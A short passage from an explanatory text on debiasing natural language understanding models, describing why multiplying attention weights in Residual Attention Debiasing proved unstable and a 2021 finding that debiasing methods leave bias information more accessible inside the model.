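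The method works better in some parts of a network than in others. *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* also tried multiplying the two models' attention weights, which determine how much each word counts. Training became unstable and the models failed, because a small change in a tiny weight on an unimportant word could greatly change the product.

The main model may still contain information about the shortcut after its answers stop following it. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) tested several methods, including the product of experts, and reports that they made information about the bias easier to find inside the model.
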